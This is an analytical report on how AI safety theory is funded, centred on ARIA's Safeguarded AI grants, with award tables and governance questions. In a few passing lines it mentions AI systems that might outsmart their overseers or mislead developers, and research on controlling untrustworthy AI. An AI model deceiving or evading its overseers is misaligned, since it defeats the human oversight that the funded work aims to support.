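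Good Ventures' *Timaeus* records two grants in January 2025, totalling $1.557 million, for the operating expenses of Timaeus, a research group. The group also has seed funding, according to ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI*. It works on singular learning theory, which studies how a network's structure affects what training is likely to find. For example, two tiny networks might each have two adjustable numbers, *a* and *b*, between −1 and 1, with an error of *a² + b²* for the first network and *a²b²* for the second. Both can reach zero error, but if *a* and *b* are picked at random, the error is below 0.0001 about 0.008% of the time for the first network and 5.6% of the time for the second, or about 700 times as often. The theory generalises this comparison to networks with many parameters, and researchers hope it will explain which of many adequate solutions a network will learn.

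*Announcing Timaeus* describes an agenda that runs from pure mathematics to machine-learning experiments, so these grants count as mixed. The large programmes look like this beside the individual grants:

| Funder | Purpose | Sum | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | Alignment projects on deep learning, April 2022 | $14.5 million | Mainly empirical, judging by the title |
| Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures | Aaronson's group, three years | $1.65 million | Theoretical |
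| Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures | Timaeus, January 2025 | $1.557 million | Mixed |
| Schmidt Sciences | 27 projects, February 2025 | About $10 million | Mainly methods for testing |

These three grants, worth $3.2 million, disprove the claim that philanthropic money for theory dried up. Establishing whether the total rose or fell would require a full count for each year.

Theory's share of philanthropic funding is more likely to have fallen than the amount it received, because Open Philanthropy, the largest funder, expanded its calls and still asked mostly for experiments. Its grants of April 2022 came to $14.5 million, and its 2025 call offered about $40 million. If theory received the same amount from both, its share would have fallen by nearly two-thirds. Theorists would then be right that the field had become more empirical, even though their own funding had not fallen.

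Small grants also matter, because a theorist may need only a salary. The Long-Term Future Fund has been one source. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* gives a range of $5,000 to $200,000 for individuals, independent researchers and new projects, and warns of delays while the fund is in transition. According to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, the fund is closing and a new one with a full-time team will replace it. The new fund will concentrate on technical safety and AI governance, and its organisers promise money that is "early-stage, fast, and tolerant of failure". Tolerance of failure suits theory well, but the organisers also expect a great deal of philanthropic money to arrive soon and want to build up organisations that can absorb it, which may do less for a mathematician working alone.

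The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, mostly gives organisations general support. Its list of grants therefore does not show how much money went to theoretical work rather than to experiments or overheads such as rent.

Philanthropists also pay for machine-checked mathematics outside AI safety. In December 2024 the non-profit Renaissance Philanthropy launched the AI for Math Fund with $9.2 million from the trading firm XTX Markets. Better proof software could help Safeguarded AI, which also depends on AI systems that can find proofs. But a donor can support such software purely to help mathematicians, so this money counts as funding for formal proof rather than for AI safety theory.

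### Who can tell good theory from bad?

Open Philanthropy considered it more sensible, wherever possible, to answer questions about today's language models with thorough experiments "than by doing math or theorizing". An experiment on an existing system gives feedback within weeks, while a theorem may take years and then turn out to rest on an assumption that no real network satisfies.

Open Philanthropy also made one of the better arguments for theory. Some questions can only be answered by searching every possible input, and no experiment can do that. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10^80 possible 20-word prompts. The problem will get worse as systems become more capable, and developers may have reason to distrust what those systems tell them. Open Philanthropy pointed out that people trust nuclear power plants and orbital rockets because of validated theories, while most current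 safety techniques rely on AI being unable to outsmart its overseers. It called for "a more principled theory" of how AI systems behave. Dalrymple made almost the same comparison with engineering to argue for proofs. The two disagreed more about which theory was ready for funding than about whether theory was necessary.

Theorists complain that funders look for answers where measurement is easy. Dalrymple's objection to finite samples is consistent with that complaint, and so is AISI's choice of subjects it considered underrated. OpenAI relies on experiments, but its *Advancing independent research AI alignment* makes a similar case. It argues that if the dominant methods fail to scale as expected, "foundational, conceptual, and uncorrelated work" outside the companies becomes especially important.

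Timaeus's fundraising suggests how funders' preferences can shape a theoretical group. With six months of money left, it asked donors on the website Manifund for enough to continue for about a year. Timaeus's *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp* presents the next stage as applying existing research to immediate, real-world problems, with new kinds of evaluation as the ultimate goal. That may have been the natural next step after the group had established its method, but a theorist responding to funders' calls would also have described the work this way.

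The best argument for funding unlikely theory is that its success is "uncorrelated" with that of experimental projects. Suppose ten experimental projects all assume that findings about today's models will carry over to much more capable ones, and this assumption has a 70% chance of being true. If it is true, each project has an independent 20% chance of success, and if it is false, all ten fail. The chance that at least one succeeds is 62%. An eleventh project of the same kind would add 1.5 percentage points. A theoretical project that does not need the assumption would add 1.9 points with only a 5% chance of success.

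If the chance were 3%, the theoretical project would add only 1.1 points and the eleventh experiment would be the better choice. The two would add the same amount at 4%. So the argument for diversification works only if someone can tell a 5% project from a 3% one, and Open Philanthropy had said that on some theoretical topics it might not be able to tell a useful proposal from a useless one. Ideas that a funder can't assess may still be good, but the funder has no good way to choose among them, and elegant mathematics can make a weak idea look strong.

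Open Philanthropy admitted that its research areas were "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with". If evaluators fund what they know, the researchers they support become the next evaluators, so unfamiliar subjects tend to remain unfamiliar. Applicants to the 2025 call had 300 words to overcome that unfamiliarity, fewer than AISI allowed. A funder can bring in outside reviewers, as Schmidt Sciences and AISI do, but in a field this small the people qualified to judge a proposal are often the applicant's collaborators or rivals.

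## Who received ARIA's money, and would they have been funded anyway?

Most of ARIA's theory money went to category theorists and verification researchers who already had established research areas. Of the 22 theory projects, only Vanessa Kosoy's clearly belonged to a specialist in AI safety theory. Most of the other grants paid for researchers to find a new use for mathematics they were already developing. Mirco Giacobbe's work on neural certificates was probably well advanced before he received his grant. ARIA's funding most likely made a difference to researchers without a university post and to the Topos Institute, which became one of the programme's largest recipients.

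### Adding up the awards

The sums ARIA has announced seem to exceed the programme's £59 million budget. ARIA offered £3.5 million for the first year of theory and £14.2 million for tooling, set aside £18 million for machine learning, and has given £22 million to cybersecurity projects, for a total of £57.7 million. The social scientists and the physical-application teams received almost £8 million on top of that.

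Every quarter, ARIA publishes its awards of more than £25,000. It names the programme and the recipient but not the strand, so the table below groups awards into strands using their dates and ARIA's lists of teams. The table covers awards signed from July 2024 to September 2025 and from January to March 2026, plus the cybersecurity money.

| Strand | Sum on offer | Awards | Number of awards |
|---|---|---|---|
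| Theory | £3.5 million for the first year | £6.1 million | 22 |
| Tooling | £14.2 million | £15.1 million | 8 |
| Social science | | £3.1 million | 6 |
| Physical applications | | £4.8 million | 9 |
| Machine learning | £18 million, later cancelled, and £1 million for proposals | £0.2 million | 2 |
| Other | | £1.1 million | 4 |
| Cybersecurity | £20 million | £22 million | 8 |
| **Total** | | **£52.4 million** | **59** |

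ARIA's *Procurement Pipeline* (2025) for July to September of that year lists most of the tooling awards. The software company Obsidian Systems got just under £4 million, the research lab Ink & Switch £3.2 million and HASH £3 million. Some of the amount above £14.2 million may be tax, because these figures include VAT where it applies. Two three-month awards from July 2025, to the Manufacturing Technology Centre and a company called Recursive Safeguarding, look like grants for writing machine-learning proposals. If there were no others, cancelling that strand cost ARIA only about £207,000 in grants.

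The *Procurement Pipeline* (2024) for October to December lists one of the nine physical-application awards, £818,134 for HASH's pharmaceutical work. The *Procurement Pipeline* (2025) for January to March lists the other eight, along with three of the social-science awards. The *Procurement Pipeline* (2025) for April to June lists the remaining three social-science awards, which range from £34,272 for the Institute for Law & AI to £1.15 million for the University of Warwick.

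The announced sums exceed the budget because they count much of the £18 million twice. ARIA said in late 2025 that it was moving this money into tooling. But the awards in the table leave only £6.6 million of the £59 million budget unspent, and less than £1 million of the awards outside cybersecurity dates from 2026. If the budget has not changed and ARIA did not cut many earlier contracts short, at least £10 million of the £18 million must have gone to cybersecurity instead.

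Theory's share of the programme is larger than the first call suggested, but still small. The £6.1 million in the table is about 10% of the budget. The true figure may be higher. Nearly all the theory grants were for 12 months from late 2024, but 15 of the 22 projects were still open in August 2026, so ARIA must have extended most of them. Its quarterly lists leave out extensions worth half the original grant or less. If every continuing project received a second year at the same rate, theory's total would be nearly £9 million, or 15%, so a fair range is 10% to 15%. The share for definitions and theorems alone would be lower, because some of the money went to work on algorithms and software.

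### The theory grants

ARIA expected to make 10 to 16 awards from its call for theory proposals. It made 22, initially worth about £5.5 million. ARIA's *Procurement Pipeline* (2024) for July to September lists 21 of them, and the last, to University College London, followed in November.

The awards don't match the 22 projects exactly. The Topos Institute and its British sister organisation, Topos Research UK, received separate grants, and Stefano Gogioso's company, Hashberg, does not appear in the lists. The median award was about £237,000. The smallest, £51,560, went to an individual, and the largest, £682,304 over two years, went to the University of Oxford.

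About 29% of the money went to recipients other than universities: the two Topos organisations, the Glasgow Lab for AI Verification, two individuals and Ashgro, an American non-profit that administers grants for AI safety projects. About a sixth went abroad, to Italy, Estonia and the United States. Many of these recipients would have found it hard to get the same money from British research councils, which normally fund universities and research institutes in Britain. ARIA's call was open to individuals, and to foreign organisations if funding them would increase the programme's benefit to the UK.

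The other 71% went to universities. Their professors already had salaries and could apply for ordinary research grants, so it is harder to argue that ARIA's money made a difference for them.

ARIA also funded six organisations in at least two strands each: Oxford, Birmingham, York, University College London, HASH and Topos (counting its two organisations as one). Together they received about £14 million, or 46% of the £30.4 million that ARIA had awarded outside cybersecurity. The universities are large and their awards often went to different people, which weakens the evidence that ARIA was funding a closed circle. But the number of awards still overstates how many organisations the programme brought in.

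### What the leaders had worked on before

The project leaders are grouped below by their earlier research. A few, such as Sam Staton and Ohad Kammar, could go in either of the two large groups.

| Main field before the programme | Project leaders | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety theory | Kosoy | 1 |
| Category theory and its applications | Bonchi; Capucci; Corfield; Gambino; Gogioso; Hadzihasanovic; Master and Mihejevs; Myers; Sobocinski; Staton; Zanasi | 11 |
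| Verification and programming languages | Abate; Calinescu; Giacobbe; Kammar; Kavvos; Komendantskaya and Atkey; Rajani and Orchard; Silva; Yoshida | 9 |
| Complexity science | Rosas | 1 |

This was to be expected from Dalrymple's plan. He wanted a formal language for many kinds of system, and the people who knew how to build one worked in mathematics and computer science departments. A theorist who had spent years on the goals of self-modifying minds would not have been an obvious choice.

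The projects' titles suggest how much these researchers had to change what they worked on. Six of the 22 titles on ARIA's programme page refer to safe or safeguarded AI, two more mention machine learning or neural networks, and another two mention world models. The other 12 could belong to ordinary projects in mathematics or computer science, such as *Monoidal Coalgebraic Metrics* and *Unified Automated Reasoning for Randomised Distributed Systems*. Titles are weak evidence, since researchers may add "safe AI" to please a funder or leave it out of a project that is entirely about AI.

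Oxford's descriptions of its own projects support the same conclusion. It describes Alessandro Abate's project as building on "the established area of certificate synthesis". Nobuko Yoshida's project is newer. It uses a theory of probabilistic session types, which are rules for how programs exchange messages, with probabilities attached, but session types were already her specialty.

ARIA justified the programme partly by claiming that very little research had gone into quantitative safety guarantees for AI. This is fair for the whole scheme, in which one system would combine a world model, a specification and a proof, but computer scientists were working on its parts, including certificates, probabilistic programs and composition, long before ARIA existed. ARIA could fund 22 theory projects within months because researchers already had the expertise.

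AI safety specialists received more from a separate ARIA budget. In 2025 the agency made 13 seed grants, worth £4.4 million, for work related to mathematics for safe AI but outside the £59 million programme. Redwood Research, an American non-profit best known for experiments on controlling untrustworthy AI, got £499,977. Ashgro got £1.16 million in three grants for projects that ARIA did not name. Together, these four grants were worth almost five times the Ashgro grant in the theory strand. They were not all for theory, so they should not be added to theory's share. But they show that ARIA was willing to fund people from the AI safety field as well as mathematicians.

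### Five funding histories

ARIA's lists cover only its own money. They still make it possible to see how the agency treated five different kinds of theorist.

| Leader | Recipient | First theory award | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanessa Kosoy | Probably Ashgro | £345,117 | Project closed by August 2026 |
| Fernando Rosas | University of Sussex | £230,434 | Still open in August 2026 |
| David Jaz Myers | Topos Research UK | £475,116 | Grant raised to £1,072,446; separate tooling contract for £1,439,364 |
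| Mirco Giacobbe | University of Birmingham | £596,349 | £583,279 for a social-science project with two colleagues |
| Matteo Capucci | Himself | £51,560 or £67,750 | Still open in August 2026 |

Kosoy's project comes closest to a case of the state funding a theorist whom philanthropy had neglected. She works at the Association of Long Term Existence and Resilience, a small non-profit, and was developing her learning-theoretic agenda years before the programme began. ARIA's list of recipients doesn't include the association, but it does include Ashgro, which probably received the grant for her project because no other project fits it. Kosoy had also been a research associate of MIRI, which turned to policy and public communication the same year ARIA's grant began.

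But that timing doesn't show that philanthropists had stopped funding her. She had worked on the subject without ARIA, so the grant may have expanded or sped up research that would have continued anyway. Extra money can still matter a great deal to a small group, since it may allow three people to work on a problem instead of one. ARIA has since closed the project, so it is a poor example of lasting public support.

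Rosas studied complex systems, and his ARIA project applies computational mechanics to world models. Computational mechanics is a method for finding the smallest model that predicts a process as well as its entire history does. For a sequence that always alternates between 0 and 1, that model has to store only the last digit. An AI safety engineer might use the same idea to decide which details a world model can leave out. Rosas could probably have kept working on complex systems with other grants, so ARIA mainly directed the method towards a new problem.

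ARIA became a major funder of Myers's institution as well as his project. The *Procurement Pipeline* (2026) for January to March records that ARIA more than doubled Topos Research UK's grant, adding £597,300 and 12 months for new, related work. ARIA had already given the two Topos organisations tooling contracts worth £2.6 million. Their awards total almost £4 million, about as much as Obsidian Systems received.

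Myers was a category theorist before the programme and would presumably have remained one. Topos seems less likely to have found £4 million elsewhere for this combination of theory and software, because research councils tend to prefer new mathematics to maintaining a software tool, and a software investor would want customers. The 2026 increase came after ARIA had decided that general-purpose AI would do more of the programme's work, so ARIA evidently still thought the language needed mathematicians.

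Giacobbe's work is the clearest case of research that was already under way. ARIA signed Birmingham's grant on 2 September 2024, and Giacobbe and his colleagues published their paper on neural certificates for computer chips before the end of the year. They had probably done most of the work by the time the money arrived, and ARIA was only one of the paper's funders. Two of the authors also worked for Amazon Web Services, which has commercial reasons to want better verification.

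The programme's best experimental result so far shouldn't be counted as research that ARIA caused, but the grant may have achieved other things. Giacobbe's ARIA project is about supermartingale certificates, which Safeguarded AI needs far more than the kind of certificate in the paper. ARIA's social-science grant also took him into privacy, a new area for him.

Capucci and David Corfield, a philosopher of mathematics who also works independently, received grants of £51,560 and £67,750. ARIA doesn't name individual grantees in its lists, so it's unclear who received which. Either sum is roughly a year's pay for one researcher. A professor who loses a grant still has a job, whereas an independent researcher may have to take up other work. Capucci later wrote the 2026 paper with Myers on joining certified machines. He might have done some of it in his spare time without the grant, but ARIA paid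 for his time, with a grant less than a third the size of the median theory award.

Timaeus, a research group outside the original theory strand, is an example of how public and philanthropic money can overlap. Good Ventures had already funded its theorists when ARIA added £186,017 for six months from the Safeguarded AI programme in February 2026.

### How much work did the grants cause?

These cases suggest that ARIA's funding had three effects. ARIA sometimes paid for research time that would not otherwise have existed, as it probably did for the independent researchers. It sometimes gave people who already had research time a new subject, as it did for Rosas. And it sometimes paid for work that would have happened in much the same form anyway, as with Giacobbe's first results. Most of the university projects probably combine the second and third effects.

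The university projects matter most because universities received most of the money. Suppose that 30% of the money for universities, and 80% of the money for other recipients, paid for theory that would not otherwise have been done. The overall figure would then be about 44%. Raising the university figure to 60% would bring the total to 66%, while raising the other figure to 100% instead would bring it to only about 50%. These percentages are guesses, but the comparison holds for any similar ones. A few successes among independent researchers therefore can't settle whether the strand as a whole was worthwhile.

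An established category theorist who spends a year on safety specifications also has less time for other subjects, such as databases or quantum computing. The funding moves a researcher into AI safety without adding to the total number of mathematicians. That shift was sensible if Dalrymple was right about the urgency of AI safety. Recruiting established mathematicians also let the programme start sooner, since training new theorists takes years. But the benefit to AI safety may not last if they return to their old subjects when their grants end.

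The seven closed projects could provide some evidence about this, but it would be easy to misread, because what researchers do after a grant is weak evidence of its effect unless one also knows what they would have done without it. If Alexandra Silva, for example, returned entirely to her earlier work on programs, her grant would have changed what she did, but only while it lasted. If Kosoy carries on with her agenda, ARIA's support may have established it, or she may have pursued it anyway.

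ARIA may have changed how the theorists worked together more than what each of them did. Under ordinary grants, nobody would have asked 22 teams from different fields to write one definition of one language. A specialist in probability could have kept publishing papers about probability without considering whether a proof checker could use them. If the teams produce the common language, ARIA will deserve much of the credit, even if every team would have been funded anyway.

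That argument depends on the language actually being produced, and the original terms were not well suited to producing it. Twelve months is a short time to hire researchers, learn other teams' mathematics and agree on a definition with them. A university that had to recruit someone might have lost several of those months. It made sense for a team with a one-year grant to begin with results it could already produce, which makes it more likely that the money paid for existing plans. ARIA's later extensions reduced this problem, but teams could not rely on them when planning their first year.

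The small number of AI safety specialists is reasonable given ARIA's aim, which was to find out whether a different kind of mathematics could make AI safe. If a field recruits only its existing members, they will keep asking the same questions. But the shortage of specialists limits what the programme can show about philanthropy. Most of these mathematicians had never worked in AI safety, so foundations could hardly have stopped funding them to work on it.

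ARIA could measure its own effect better by following the theory applicants it narrowly rejected, who presumably had similar abilities and interests to the successful ones. If most of them did much the same research with other money, ARIA's grants probably caused little of the work they paid for. If most returned to topics unrelated to AI, the grants probably did change what people studied. ARIA already collects information each year about the impact of its grants, and its procurement plans for 2025 included £50,000 for interviews with funded researchers. Interviewing a few dozen unsuccessful applicants as well would cost little, and their answers would be more informative than those of grantees, who have a reason to say the money was essential.

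## How dependable is a state research agency as a home for theory?

ARIA is better at starting theoretical work than at sustaining it. Ministers cannot dissolve the agency before 2032, and the government has planned its funding up to 2030. But Safeguarded AI ends in December 2027, ARIA's leaders do not want the agency to remain the main funder of anything it starts, and the programme's thesis names no successor to the theory strand. Foundations promise theorists no more than this, though they usually change their minds at a different point in a grant and with less scrutiny.

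| | ARIA | A large foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A programme director, with the chief executive's approval | Donors and trustees, usually on the advice of their staff |
| How long the money lasts | Three to five years for a programme, but often less for a grant | Often one to three years for a grant |
| Who can inspect the decision | Auditors and Parliament; the public sees the sums but few of the reasons | Mostly whoever the foundation chooses to tell |
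| What a change of mind costs grantees | The project can close at a quarterly review | The grant usually runs its course, but there may not be another |

### A bet that a committee would have refused

A director at ARIA has to convince very few people. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Work of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency* (2025), the transcript of a hearing on 3 September, records Gur's defence of this arrangement. An MP asked whether the outside experts who oversee ARIA's climate-cooling programme could stop a project. Gur said they could not, because he did not want decisions "ultimately made by committee". He thought a committee would settle on whatever its most cautious members could accept.

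A simple calculation supports his view. Suppose one expert in ten would back a particular theoretical programme. If five randomly chosen experts vote on it, the chance of a majority in favour is less than 1%. If eight randomly chosen directors each have their own budget, the chance that at least one backs it is 57%. ARIA's first cohort had eight directors, including Dalrymple.

The same arithmetic also favours bad ideas that one expert in ten likes. It makes a programme vulnerable when its director leaves, because a successor chosen at random would have only a one in ten chance of sharing the director's conviction. ARIA avoided this by replacing Dalrymple with Ammann, who already worked on the programme, but even she changed its main aim. In another field, work on a planned programme about collective decision-making has paused while its director is on extended leave, according to ARIA's *Annual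 Report + Accounts 2025—26* (2026).

As a precaution, ARIA told its second cohort of directors to explore at least one other idea before the one they arrived with, and it publishes each thesis for comment before a programme begins. It has no similar step for ending work. Four people decided to end the £18 million machine-learning strand in a conversation and a call, and the public explanation came afterwards. A few weeks of comment would have delayed a sensible decision, but they would also have let someone argue for keeping the demonstration of provably safe controllers.

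Foundations also leave the judgement to a few people. Open Philanthropy admitted that its research areas reflected what its evaluators already knew. But Britain has only one ARIA, while a theorist who fails to interest one foundation can try several others.

### Three to five years

At the hearing, the Labour MP Allison Gardner worried that researchers would have to look for new funding just as their work began to produce results. Gur answered that a successful programme might lead to a second or a third. Matt Clifford, then ARIA's chair, saw a greater danger in dependence on one funder. If nobody else wanted to take over the work after three or five years, he said, "then that is a failure". He also said that ARIA was "not trying to do basic research".

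Clifford drew this rule from his experience as a venture capitalist. It suits start-ups, which ought to find customers or other investors, better than it suits mathematics. Ammann's model for the theory strand, Codd's relational database, shows why. Codd published his paper in 1970, the first paper on the language that became SQL appeared in 1974, and the first commercial SQL database went on sale in 1979. A programme as long as Safeguarded AI that started with Codd's paper would have ended before the 1974 paper appeared. Gur gave the committee the similar example of the messenger-RNA technology behind some Covid vaccines. DARPA funded early work on the technology, which took about a decade to prove its value.

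ARIA's income is also less certain than a four-year plan suggests. Parliament approves the agency's spending limits annually, and as of July 2026 ARIA had been allocated a grant only for 2026–27. This is normal for a British public body. A foundation needs no annual vote, but nothing obliges its donor to stay in the field. Foundations do sometimes make longer initial commitments. Open Philanthropy gave Scott Aaronson's group three years of support at the start, while most of ARIA's theory teams began with 12 months.

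### Red, amber, green

ARIA's directors review their projects every quarter and rate each one red, amber or green. Gur told the MPs with some pride that Suraj Bramhavar, who runs a programme on computer hardware, had decided within six months that two of his projects were not what he had thought, and ARIA moved to shut them down. This practice helps protect public money, but it makes funding less secure for the researchers who receive it.

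Suppose each quarterly review carries a 5% chance of ending the grant. A team with a two-year grant faces seven reviews before the end, so it has about a 30% chance of losing the grant early. A professor can absorb that risk, but someone who left a permanent job to work on the grant may not be able to. Quarterly reviews are also a particular problem for theorists, because a proof two months from completion can look much like one that will never work.

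ARIA is likely to get stricter about which projects it keeps funding. In its 2025–26 report, it added "portfolio management too passive" to its top strategic risks and explained that its model relies on directors' freedom to cut projects and move money at short notice. It does not try to spend its whole budget each year, so a theory team cannot count on receiving unspent money.

The change of direction in Safeguarded AI hurt the applicants for the cancelled grant most. The theory and tooling teams kept their contracts. Nobody outside ARIA can tell whether the seven closed theory projects ended normally or got red ratings.

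When a foundation cuts a group's funding, it tends to do so at renewal. This gives the group more time to plan, but the loss can be just as serious. Timaeus, for instance, had six months of funding left when it appealed to donors on Manifund.

### What outsiders can find out

ARIA is exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone ask a public body for its records. Gur told the committee that this was "not a mandate to operate in secret". ARIA publishes its larger awards every quarter, and its list of planned contracts (ARIA, 2026) includes even a £35,000 transcription tool to be bought without competition. But an applicant's rivals, or a journalist, cannot use the Act to demand the reviewers' comments on a theory proposal or the reasons for closing a project.

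The exemption does not cover environmental information, which the public has a right to under separate regulations. Someone used those regulations to ask about ARIA's work on measuring the Earth's climate system, and ARIA replied that the material was not environmental. The ICO (2025), Britain's information regulator, disagreed. ARIA then released all but a small portion, which it withheld on grounds including commercial confidentiality. Prospect's *Uncovering the secrets of ARIA* (2025) found ARIA's original argument absurd. The ruling does little to help people seeking information about Safeguarded AI, however, because a grant for category theory would be hard to classify as environmental information.

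The National Audit Office audits ARIA's accounts, which can confirm that the money went where ARIA says it did, but not that the mathematics was worth funding. Parliament can ask broader questions. The House of Lords Science and Technology Committee questioned Gur and Clifford in November 2024 (*Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA)*, 2024), and the Commons hearing followed ten months later. The Commons discussion of ethics, failure and funding terms used examples from climate, brain and computing research, not Safeguarded AI. Clifford told the MPs that ARIA was not yet at the stage of moving money between programmes according to what worked. Less than three months later, ARIA announced that it had cancelled Safeguarded AI's machine-learning strand and was moving the money elsewhere within the programme.

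Public scrutiny can still have quick effects. In September 2026 Clifford took a job at the AI company Anthropic and planned to remain ARIA's chair. A government department had reviewed the overlap and approved safeguards, according to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons committee, called the overlap "a clear conflict of interest" in a letter to the minister for AI (House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Clifford resigned three days later (Times Higher Education, *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*, 2026). He would stay until 6 November while the government began to look for a successor (Figueiredo, *UK research agency chair to step down amid concerns over Anthropic role*, 2026).

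Onwurah's letter did not mention Safeguarded AI, and ARIA had changed the programme's direction long before Clifford took the job. But the conflict was relevant to the programme because Safeguarded AI now relies on general-purpose models from companies like Anthropic. Foundation trustees seldom have to answer to a legislature in this way.

Foundations can choose to be more candid. Open Philanthropy told applicants which kinds of theory it doubted and admitted that it might not recognise a good proposal, which is more than ARIA has said about its closed projects. ARIA could copy an arrangement from its own climate-cooling programme, where the experts who oversee the work have access to all the information about its projects and can publicly raise concerns at any time without ARIA's permission. A few mathematicians with the same rights could explain why theory projects had closed, without having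 the power to block unfashionable projects.

### The grants to American companies

Journalists used ARIA's published awards to start an argument about who benefits from its money. In May 2026 the Guardian and the website Democracy for Sale published a joint investigation. In *Dominic Cummings’ "moonshot" agency awarded £52m to US tech firms*, Amin and Wichers counted £52 million awarded to 12 recipients, out of about £400 million that ARIA had allocated in two years. Nine were based in the United States, and three had American parent companies and had set up British arms shortly before their awards. One of these, the investment firm Pillar VC, incorporated its British subsidiary a day before it got £10.9 million to run fellowships for AI researchers. Rain Neuromorphics, a chip company backed by OpenAI's Sam Altman, got nearly £9 million, and the reporters could not establish whether it was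 still trading.

Onwurah said it was unclear how such grants met ARIA's legal duty to benefit the UK. ARIA replied that over 80% of its funding went to teams based in the UK, and that it funded international organisations to bring scientific capabilities to Britain, under contracts meant to protect the benefits. The two sets of figures are compatible, since £52 million is 13% of £400 million, so the disagreement is about what makes a recipient British. ARIA's terms encourage companies to form subsidiaries, even though new ones look suspicious. Normal Computing, which got £6 million, said that its contract required a British presence and that it had since reinvested about 150% of the award in the UK. That answers the complaint about the timing of the subsidiaries better than the complaint about value, because ARIA does not normally take shares or intellectual property in the companies it funds.

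None of the reported criticism concerned Safeguarded AI. The article names six of the 12 recipients, whose grants were for computing, brain technology, fellowships, business courses and networking events. It does not identify the other six, so a connection to the programme remains possible. The programme has American grantees, but those in its theory strand, such as Ashgro, are non-profits rather than companies with Silicon Valley investors.

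The dispute could still affect theorists. About a sixth of the first theory funding went abroad, and some of the people best qualified for this work live outside Britain. If ARIA responded to the criticism by making foreign grants harder to get, it would lose one of its advantages over the research councils.

### After December 2027

Ammann expects other people to build the most important applications of the programme's tools after it ends. Work in the theory and tooling strands is open-source or permissively licensed by default, so they will be free to use it, but someone will still have to be paid to fix bugs. Her thesis lists maintenance, documentation, standards and governance among the things ARIA is "still trying to figure out". Four maintainers at £100,000 each would cost £400,000 a year, less than 3% of what ARIA has awarded for tooling, but programmes with an end date are badly suited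 to funding work that needs money every year.

The programme has also moved to a different area within ARIA, *Trust Everything, Everywhere*. That area's web page was previously the page for "Mathematics for Safe AI", the heading under which Ammann still placed the programme in May 2026. The change does not alter existing contracts, but ARIA builds programmes and makes seed grants within these areas, and the old one had produced 13 seed grants in 2025. A theorist looking for the next such call will no longer find an ARIA area with mathematics for AI safety in its name.

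The new heading has room for some theory. It also covers a programme on how AI agents can negotiate and check one another's claims, to which ARIA has committed nearly £50 million. ARIA's *Scaling Trust*, the thesis for that programme, invites hackers, roboticists, game theorists and cryptographers to take part. Cryptographers could help with a problem Ammann has left open, which is how to let an outsider check a proof without seeing the system's private details. Researchers who study string diagrams or singular learning theory would find it harder to fit their work into the programme.

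ARIA has extended other programmes. Bramhavar's work on computing led to a £50 million laboratory for testing AI hardware, and the director of its brain-technology programme has begun a second programme. If Ammann has the usual three-year term, she will still be a director when Safeguarded AI ends and could propose a follow-on programme. But after the turn to cybersecurity, verified software would be easier to justify than more definitions and theorems, especially if the common language is still unfinished.

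Elsewhere, theorists can look to AISI, which has more money but no second round of the Alignment Project planned for 2026, and to Schmidt Sciences, whose latest call offered grants of up to three years and no longer excluded formal verification. The AI for Math Fund has supported proof software, and university mathematicians can return to the research councils. Most of the individual researchers could probably find support from one of these funders. Funding for the common language will be harder to find. A mathematics panel may regard it as software, AISI has organised its theory work around other questions, and neither Open Philanthropy nor Schmidt Sciences has asked for anything like it. If the teams have not finished it by the end of 2027, they may have to complete it in time funded by other grants.
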